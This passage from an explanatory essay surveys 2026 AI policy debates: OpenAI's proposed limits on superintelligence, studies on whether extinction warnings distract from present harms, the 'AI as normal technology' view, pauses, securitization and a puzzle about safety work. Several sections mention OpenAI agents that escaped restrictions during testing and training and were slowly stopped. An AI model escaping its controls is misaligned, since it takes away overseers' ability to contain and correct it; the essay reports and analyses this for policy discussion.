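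Bills in Congress would go further, but they remain proposals. In October Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating. The Next Web reported that the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that the draft would override some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. A requirement to prove imminent danger suits a weapon that somebody is about to use, but it is poorly suited to lock-in, since the harm may build up slowly and become obvious only when nobody can undo it.

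In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, 1,386 employees of leading AI developers made a broader request. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They argued that competitive pressure makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, but they did not ask for an immediate pause. In September, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that OpenAI was also looking for outside help to slow the race.

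On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal. They suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before each step up. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman as writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender "humanity's control over its own future". They appealed to permanence, which the state laws leave out, and did so without adding up future lives.

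A limit needs a measure, and The Next Web reported that OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that using it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. If Kaplan is right, a developer could stay under the limit while its models became much more capable.

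A developer would not yet break any law by exceeding OpenAI's proposed limits, but it would by concealing a critical safety incident from California's Office of Emergency Services.

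## Does treating AI as an existential threat do more harm than good?

Warnings about extinction from AI influence what newspapers print, what companies build and what powers governments claim. Even if the danger is real, acting on the warnings could leave people worse off. Some critics believe the warnings already do more harm than good, though they disagree about what the harm is.

### Distraction from present harms

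A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to this and similar complaints, asks why people shouldn't care about both. The House of Lords has also said that apocalyptic fears are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

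These complaints assume that people who hear about extinction will pay less attention to biased software, fake videos or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

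Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the average rating.

| What people rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
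| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance (an adjusted P of 0.051, against the usual limit of 0.05) and did not recur in the larger Study 3. The paper's title is therefore slightly too strong, but the evidence is clearly against a large effect. Participants consistently thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

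The experiments provide less evidence about institutions. Survey participants can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on runaway AI has less time for biased hiring software. Research funders and regulators face similar limits, and they may hear the same warnings for years, whereas the participants read five headlines once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accordingly treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

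A better test would compare how legislators divided their time between present harms and existential risk before and after the warnings of 2023. American state legislators introduced about 700 AI-related bills in 2024, but that total doesn't show how many dealt with present harms, or how many more such bills there might have been without the warnings.

Another complaint is that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products sound powerful and attracting investors. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid progress that followed made people worry about extinction.

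Campaigners for AI safety may have more reason than campaigners against bias to worry about the effect of extinction warnings. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that these warnings have not produced lasting public pressure for regulation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. That might win more support for AI laws in general, but a law about chatbots and mental health would do little to stop anyone from stealing a model's weights.

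### AI as an ordinary technology

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose basing policy on estimates of extinction risk. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they instead present AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in charge. They argue that drastic restrictions meant for a superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be normal.

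Part of their case is that AI will change the economy slowly, because an invention has an effect only after companies have built products with it and people have reorganised their work around them. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned their factories. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because it was unsafe to let them learn by crashing.

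Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system, however capable, has power only if it gets access to money, machines or information, so people can limit the harm it does even if its goals are wrong. They can restrict its access, audit its work and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor also want to protect the likely targets of misuse, because a model often cannot detect misuse itself. A model writing a persuasive email cannot distinguish a shop from a fraudster, but an email filter can look for suspicious patterns across many messages.

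They call this approach resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands. The two approaches can conflict, as the table shows.

| Policy | If AI remains a normal technology | If superintelligence is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers | Useful | Useful |
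| Encouraging open-weight models | Strengthens defenders and spreads power | Could release something nobody can control |
| Requiring licences to build AI, or banning open-weight models | Concentrates the market and leaves many users exposed to the same flaw | Might help governments contain it |

Besides the measures that are useful either way, Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously encourage open models. They reject licences and bans.

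Events in 2026 have cast doubt on some of these claims. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", but OpenAI's runaway agents of July and September were still in testing or training. The original essay also predicted that a badly behaved system would fail in minor tasks and be shut down and redesigned immediately, but OpenAI was slow to stop its agents both times.

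Those incidents support the advice to restrict what AI systems can reach, since the agents got out through gaps in the restrictions. They also count against the guide's suggestion that control "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

Both researchers also now give more attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI. They barely discussed it in 2025. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organisation that would, among other things, measure progress towards recursive self-improvement.

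Their best recent evidence that it has not arrived is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a study from July 2026. Researchers gave leading AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a very small sample, and companies have released stronger models since. Still, the study supports Kapoor and colleagues' distinction between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and research that requires judgement about what is worth trying.

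The claim about slow economic change has held up better. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, examines whether AI is a normal technology. Kapoor and Narayanan report that Thompson, a journalist, worries far more than they do about weapons and cyberattacks but accepts their economic argument, because growth has been average and American unemployment is below 5%.

However, slow adoption does little to protect against the dangers that worry Thompson. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in reply that an attacker does not have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator before using AI to cause harm. Their original essay also leaves out military AI, so it offers no reassurance about an AI-assisted war.

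Resilience has a more basic limit, because a society can recover from a disaster only if some people survive and remain free to rebuild. Independent courts, spare transformers and stocks of protective equipment all make a catastrophe less likely to become permanent. That is a strong reason to pay for them, even for people who think superintelligence is coming. But if an AI system or a dictator had already taken permanent control, it would be too late to recover.

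### Delay and abandonment

Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction, opposes shutting AI down. Vermeer argued in Scientific American that a shutdown makes sense only if people don't care much about AI's benefits. They do care, and Vermeer thinks they shouldn't give up those benefits to avoid "a potential but highly uncertain catastrophe", even extinction.

A shutdown would mean losing valuable benefits, but it could still do more good than harm. A passenger who badly wants to reach Tokyo will still refuse to board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, but can wait for a safer one.

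Suppose that advanced AI would save 2 million lives a year. A five-year delay would then lead to 10 million deaths that AI would have prevented, equal to about 0.12% of the people alive today. Counting only lives, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.12 percentage points. A century-long ban would lead to 200 million such deaths, so it would have to lower the chance by about 2.4 points. Someone who put the risk at 5%, and thought that either policy would cut it by a tenth (0.5 points), should support the delay and oppose the ban. These figures are invented and leave out any other effects AI might have, but they show why an argument against abandoning AI may not work against postponing it.

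Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but object to treating preservation of the status quo as a goal in itself. Their account of adoption also suggests that a short delay would do less harm than it seems. If clinical trials are the bottleneck for new medicines, getting a better model a year later may not delay a cure by a full year. A government could use that year to speed up the trials.

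But a delay can unintentionally become permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that fear of accidents provoked a powerful backlash against nuclear power in many countries, and that people generally think the backlash severely limited what the technology achieved. A government that wanted to pause AI without abandoning it would have to decide in advance what evidence would end the pause. It would also have to consider whether developers elsewhere would stop too, because a pause that only changed who built the first superintelligence might not make anyone safer.

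Vermeer would instead reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases and watch more closely for pandemics. Vermeer also thinks AI safety research is worth supporting even for people who doubt the extinction argument, because it prevents smaller and more certain harms. These measures would preserve most of AI's benefits, but apart from the safety research, they mostly protect against weapons and would do little to stop a coup or regain control of an AI system.

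### Security language and emergency powers

In the 1990s the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed a theory of securitization. A leader presents something as a threat to the survival of a state, or of something else people value, and argues that the threat justifies measures outside normal politics. If the audience agrees, the leader can bypass debates and legal limits that would usually apply, whether or not the threat is real.

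An existential threat is almost ideal for this purpose, because nearly any sacrifice seems small beside extinction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan describe three signs of an extraordinary measure:

- it restricts people before any harm has occurred;
- it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the makers of a tool that criminals misuse;
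- it relies on executive orders or emergency powers instead of ordinary lawmaking.

They think a measure needs a stronger justification the more of these signs it shows.

They also describe how such measures could spread. A government that wanted to keep dangerous AI away from everyone else would have to license developers and restrict open-weight models, then tighten the rules as training became cheaper. Large companies could probably afford the licences more easily than small ones, so the rules might protect them from competition. Officials might also limit what researchers could publish. A policy intended to prevent a catastrophe could then give a few people exclusive access to powerful AI, which makes a coup easier.

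Past cases give this worry some support. Terrorists' use of dynamite helped justify the growth of FBI surveillance. The US government later restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the encryption rules, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Restrictions imposed in the name of security can therefore be temporary, but people may have to fight for years to remove them.

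US policy in 2025 and 2026 only partly fits the theory. Many scientists and company leaders have described AI as an existential threat, but the officials who would have to declare an emergency have mostly not accepted this. President Trump and the Pentagon both dismissed such fears in September 2026. Trump's order against state AI laws relied on executive power, but its purpose was to limit regulation.

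Rivalry with China has had more influence on federal policy. The government has restricted exports of advanced chips, which Kapoor and Narayanan consider a modest measure because countries often limit sales of sensitive goods. Trump, worried about falling behind China, has also used security language to argue against restricting American developers, nearly the opposite of what critics of extinction warnings usually predict.

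People can still use claims that AI is exceptional to support a race, since someone who accepts every warning about AI's power could conclude that the United States should build it faster. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that because AI is not normal, the West must keep control of AI's direction and must not slow its own defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

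The government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk looks more like an extraordinary measure. Kapoor and Narayanan cite it as a worrying example of state control over AI, but they do not show that fear of extinction motivated it.

People can also take the danger seriously without wanting emergency powers. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that AI could help terrorists kill thousands or millions of people, but she rejects strict nonproliferation as the remedy. California and New York passed their catastrophic-risk laws through their legislatures.

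Ordinary laws may even be the best protection against securitization. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that governments that don't invest in resilience now may later have to take extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective. Few legislators would insist on careful debate after an AI-assisted attack killed a million people, but they could decide beforehand which emergency powers a government may use, when those powers expire and how courts can review them.

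### Could safety measures make the eventual failure worse?

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) suggest in *AI Safety* that attempts to make AI safer may increase the harm it eventually does. They offer this as a puzzle, and assume for the sake of argument that AI threatens humanity. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a death.

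Applied to AI, the argument has four premises.

1. A serious AI failure is certain to happen. (They suggest counting any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make matters worse.

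Suppose that AI gains one unit of power each year, and that the damage from its first failure is the square of its power. If it would fail in year 3 without safety measures, causing 9 units of damage, and safety measures delay that failure until year 6, the damage rises to 36 units.

The comparison changes if failure is not certain. If the same measures gave AI an 80% chance of never failing, and otherwise delayed the failure until year 6, the expected damage would be

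0.2 × 36 = 7.2

which is less than 9. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety is unlikely to improve quickly enough. It depends on fallible people and devices, and it requires ever more precise control as AI becomes more powerful, whereas a powerful system can do great damage without any precision. Even if AI became equally good at protecting people and harming them, the balance would fluctuate, and one bad moment could be enough.

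These are good reasons to expect safety to be difficult, but they don't make failure certain. If the chance of failure is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance that AI ever fails is only about 19%. But if human error keeps the risk from falling below 0.1% a year, failure becomes more likely than not within about 700 years. Anyone who accepts the first premise therefore rejects the time of perils hypothesis, at least for AI.

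The second premise is weaker if there is a limit to how bad a failure can be. An AI system that could kill everyone in year 3 could not kill more people in year 6, and delaying the failure until then would give everyone three more years of life. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their argument would no longer hold at such a limit, but they doubt that the harm from AI has one, since AI could also enslave or torture people. They also concede that some measures both delay a failure and reduce the damage. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab them as she fell. Similarly, an AI agent that can reach only a few systems is less likely to cause a disaster, and would do less damage if it did.

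The third premise is more plausible for some kinds of safety work than for others. Narayanan and Kapoor say that alignment training was instrumental in making language models commercial products, and Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AI which seems safe could attract more funding and so become dangerous sooner. But a commenter on *AI safety a climb to Armageddon*, an online discussion of the paper, objects that the main safety measure critics of safety work should consider is a pause, which would limit how powerful AI becomes before it fails. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument, so the argument could support strict limits on AI as easily as it could discourage safety research.

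They also consider whether people could learn from a first failure and prevent later ones. They answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they will make the next one worse too. But people can learn before 10,000 people die. The runaway agents of 2026 killed nobody, yet after its models escaped, OpenAI built a faster way to stop them. Tests can prevent a failure without making a later one worse if they find such faults while AI is still fairly weak and get developers to stop until they have fixed them.
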